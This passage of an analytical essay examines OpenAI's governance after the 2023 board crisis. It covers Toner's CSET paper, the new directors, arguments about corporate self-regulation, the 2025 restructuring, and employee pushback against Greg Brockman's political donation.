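Microsoft (2026) still described its licence as exclusive in February 2026, but on 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced that it no longer was. OpenAI's products will normally still appear on Azure first, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030. These payments now have a total cap, which GeekWire, citing The Information, reported as $38 billion.

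The April agreement weakens Olson's point about Azure. In 2023 OpenAI had to host all its models on Azure, so a business that wanted them had a strong reason to become a Microsoft customer. Existing customers still face the cost of moving, but a business choosing a cloud provider now can get the same products from one of Microsoft's competitors.

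## The departed directors and the worth of self-governance

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats in the deal that brought Altman back. On the *Crash Course* podcast, Olson discussed an earlier dispute between Toner and Altman over a paper Toner had co-written that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Olson granted that the paper hurt OpenAI but argued that boards are supposed to push back.

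### Toner's paper

*Decoding Intentions* came out in October 2023 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown research centre where Toner worked. According to CSET's summary, it is about "costly signals", statements or actions that make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if the sender backs down. Governments and companies can use them to make their promises about AI believable. Most of the paper is not about OpenAI. Two of its three case studies are about governments, and the third is about companies that release large language models.

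That third study discusses the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4 to describe the model's risks. According to the study, the card didn't work well as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, accepting that it might lose revenue by waiting.

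Olson summed up the paper's criticism of OpenAI as "frantic corner cutting", but the paper uses that phrase to describe other companies. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the full sentence, which praises Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The paper's example is Google, which created a fast-track "green lane" through its internal reviews to release products sooner. It also suggests that OpenAI had an innocent reason for testing ChatGPT less thoroughly than GPT-4, since customers were already using the underlying model widely. The paper criticized OpenAI for setting off a race the company said it wanted to avoid, which is a milder charge than careless work.

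Altman nevertheless reprimanded Toner. In an email that The New York Times saw and Futurism described, he said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. His concern was reasonable, since a regulator could quote a director's published criticism against the company.

Olson's defence of Toner applies better to the vote to fire Altman than to the paper, because a director can push back in a board meeting without publishing anything. But OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission, and a race among AI companies to skip safety reviews is plainly relevant to that mission. Biddle made a similar point about the firing in *For OpenAI's CEO, the rules don't apply*, a newsletter for Coda Story, and objected to the phrase "failed coup" because of OpenAI's unusual structure.

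Altman's response probably damaged him more than the paper damaged OpenAI. The Decoder, citing a New Yorker report based on an unnamed source, writes that he met directors one at a time to try to have Toner replaced. When the directors compared notes, they found that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

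Toner's seat mattered so much because, without her, the three staff members would have outnumbered the two remaining outsiders and could have chosen new directors themselves. Altman needed four of the six directors to remove her, so even with Brockman and Sutskever he had to win over D'Angelo or McCauley. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, argued that Altman wanted this majority and that the paper was a pretext. That is a guess about motive, and it assumes that Sutskever would have voted with Altman, although Sutskever had spent much of the year collecting evidence against him.

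### The new directors

Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner later said a company lawyer had pressured her to give up her seat, which she called an "intimidation" tactic. According to a second article in Futurism, the lawyer claimed that the directors would break the law by not resigning immediately, because they would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. Only Toner's account is public. The reported argument makes the company's survival the directors' overriding duty, although OpenAI had told its own investors that the mission came before their money.

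Olson contrasts the old directors with the "safe pair of hands" who replaced them. The contrast is fair for Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, but it fits D'Angelo less well, since he had voted to fire Altman and was now one of the three people in charge.

Olson also described all three of the old independent directors as having ties to effective altruism. This was accurate for Toner and McCauley. The news site Semafor had made the same claim about D'Angelo, and the journalist Garrison Lovely looked into it in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* Semafor's evidence was that D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds a large foundation aligned with the movement, and that he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Semafor also said D'Angelo had repeated the movement's concerns about AI, but gave no examples.

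None of the long-time effective altruists whom Lovely asked thought that D'Angelo was one of them. The movement's main online forum had mentioned Toner 87 times and McCauley 24 times, but D'Angelo never. A man can share a movement's views without appearing on its forum, so this doesn't prove that he had no sympathy for it. But a seat on Asana's board is a business connection, and Olson should have limited the label to two directors. (OpenAI had made the opposite mistake before the firing, when it said that none of its directors were effective altruists.)

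The correction matters because the label made the firing look like the work of one movement. Two of the four people who voted for it, D'Angelo and Sutskever, had co-founded companies worth billions and held senior positions in them. Lovely asked whether the two effective altruists were supposed to have infected D'Angelo and Sutskever with their inexperience, and thought it was a stretch to put most of the blame on the effective altruists.

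In a separate column, Olson joined many others in criticizing the board for being all male. Fortune (2023) quoted Emily Bell, of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, joking that humanity's future would be "in the most ethical of man hands". Kay Firth-Butterfield, a former head of AI at the World Economic Forum, told VentureBeat that oversight by other groups was especially important because white men had created most of the data OpenAI used to train its models.

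In a 2024 column about women in AI, Olson argued that a team without women is less likely to notice bias before it gets into a product, citing an Amazon recruitment tool that weeded out women's CVs. A survey for Bloomberg Opinion found that women held 122 of the 686 jobs at OpenAI that involved building AI systems, or 18%, the lowest share among the leading firms surveyed. Her argument is stronger for engineers than for directors, who rarely look at training data.

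OpenAI dealt with the complaint fairly quickly. In March 2024 it gave Altman his board seat back and appointed three women: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had run or advised large organizations, much like Taylor and Summers. The board had women again, but still no director like Toner, who studied AI policy for a living and had published her criticism of the company.

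Some observers had expected the new board to be harder on Altman. In late November 2023, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* suggested that the new directors and the promised investigation could still threaten his position. Neither did, and the law firm that investigated found that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

### Can a company restrain itself?

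Olson said on the podcast that a governance structure that looks built to help humanity "will still ultimately serve the purpose of its investors". She cited three other AI companies in support.

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 and then tried for years to turn it into a "Global Interest Company" with more independence from its owner, but Google never allowed it. Anthropic and Inflection were both public benefit corporations, whose directors still answer to shareholders.

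These cases support her conclusion to different degrees. DeepMind's case shows that an owner may refuse to give up control, but it doesn't show how the new structure would have worked, since nobody tried it. Inflection looks like better evidence now than it did in December 2023. Within four months, Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection's legal form did not stop them from leaving.

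Anthropic is the most interesting of the three because Toner's paper had used it as the good example. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always paid too little attention to the harm current AI can do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Khlaaf would therefore not count this as the failure of a good structure. The change does show that a company can withdraw a promise it made to itself. But competition can push a company to do this even if its investors ask for nothing, so the case fits a broader claim about commercial pressure better than Olson's claim about investors.

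Three law scholars and policy writers went further than Olson. In *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, published on the legal site Lawfare a week after Altman's return, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) called meaningful self-regulation through "clever corporate forms" a chimera. They argued that if society wants to slow AI down, governments will have to do it.

They argue that a company that wants both safety and sales has to choose between them repeatedly, and that sales tend to win over time. The labour market makes this worse, because engineers will prefer a company that offers secure jobs to one whose board says that destroying the company might be consistent with its mission. Investors may have the same preference.

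Lostri and colleagues compare this with cybersecurity, where the US government relied on voluntary standards for decades while companies went on selling insecure software. The government eventually concluded that software makers needed to be more accountable. Lostri and colleagues argue only that AI companies won't restrain themselves. They don't claim that strict AI regulation would be good on balance, and they accept that it could delay real benefits.

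In her podcast remark, Olson predicted whom these structures end up serving and did not call for regulation. One can accept her prediction and still think governments would do a worse job.

The Lawfare article also assumed that the directors fired Altman mainly because he was moving too fast, perhaps after a letter from researchers about a breakthrough called Q*. Later sworn testimony suggests that they fired him because they doubted his honesty. This makes OpenAI a poorer test of whether a board can slow down AI development, but the board's failure to enforce its decision is just as relevant whatever its reasons were.

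Toner and McCauley reached the stronger conclusion themselves. In May 2024 they argued in The Economist that no AI company can be trusted to regulate itself, as Hetzner reported. Taylor and Summers published a reply in the same magazine, which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, called deeply misleading. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus wrote that the new board had "just made its loyalties clear". That is a lot to infer from one article, since directors of any organization would defend it against former colleagues.

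The best reply to both Olson and Lawfare is that the board did fire Altman. Its legal power worked as designed, and a better-designed or better-prepared board might have made the decision last. Lovely's article offers a useful comparison with Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, where employees tried to force him out in 2018 over dishonesty and reckless risks. They had no power to remove him, so they resigned, and he carried on until his businesses collapsed in 2022. OpenAI's directors could at least make the issue public.

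That may be so, but the better design usually needs the agreement of founders and investors, who have just seen what a powerful board can do to them. Google had turned down DeepMind's plan even before the OpenAI crisis. After 2023, OpenAI's investors asked for less independence from shareholders, and they had the money to insist on it.

### Olson's later columns

OpenAI announced in 2024 that it wanted to separate its business from the charity. In May 2025 it decided to keep the charity in control but still turn the capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation.

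In *OpenAI Can't Have It Both Ways With the Money*, Olson (2025) wrote the day after the announcement that people might cheer because the board has a fiduciary duty to everyone. She thought investors had more reason to cheer, because OpenAI also appeared to be removing the 100-times cap on their returns. If an early investor's share grew to 300 times the original investment, the investor would keep all of it, whereas under the old rules two thirds would have gone to the charity.

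The terms of OpenAI's fundraising support her reading. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, the investment round led by SoftBank required the company to complete a restructuring by the end of 2025, and an earlier round had set a two-year deadline. Tens of billions of dollars depended on the restructuring. Investors could change the company's structure without board seats by making the change a condition of their funding.

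Axios noted that a future nonprofit board could in theory fire OpenAI's leaders again, but considered this extremely unlikely because Altman now had the board "much more tightly under his control". In her April 2026 column, Olson agreed that this was unlikely, but thought the board might push Altman to rein in his "pharaonic" spending for the sake of investors' returns.

A board that Altman controls wouldn't do that. If Olson is right, the directors can still restrain him, but they are more likely to do it over money than over the mission. This is close to what she predicted in 2023.

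### How OpenAI is governed now

Under the structure that took effect in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, including one that lets a safety committee of the foundation's board halt a model's release. State officials now back OpenAI's internal rules, which partly answers the argument in Lawfare, but the fact that they had to step in also partly supports it.

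The foundation also received about 26% of the company's shares. It is far richer than the old charity, but most of its wealth now depends on OpenAI's value. The directors in 2023 could risk the company without risking a fortune that the charity might spend on other good causes. Their successors can't, which would probably make them hesitate regardless of Altman or Microsoft.

In 2026, OpenAI's staff, who had defeated the board in 2023, opposed one of the executives they had helped to bring back. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Many employees disagreed with him. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) shows that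 OpenAI workers' political donations were in line with those of its competitor, Anthropic.

In the autumn, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Lovely, who had written about D'Angelo in 2023, obtained internal messages about the dispute. Semafor wrote in its headline that employees "forced" Brockman to back down (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). There had also been a public backlash, so the staff may not deserve all the credit.

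Employees can therefore check OpenAI's leaders when enough of them care. But Brockman's donation was his own money, and giving it up cost the staff nothing. Stopping a profitable product would reduce the value of their shares. The board's decision threatened to do the same in 2023, and nearly all of the staff sided with Altman.
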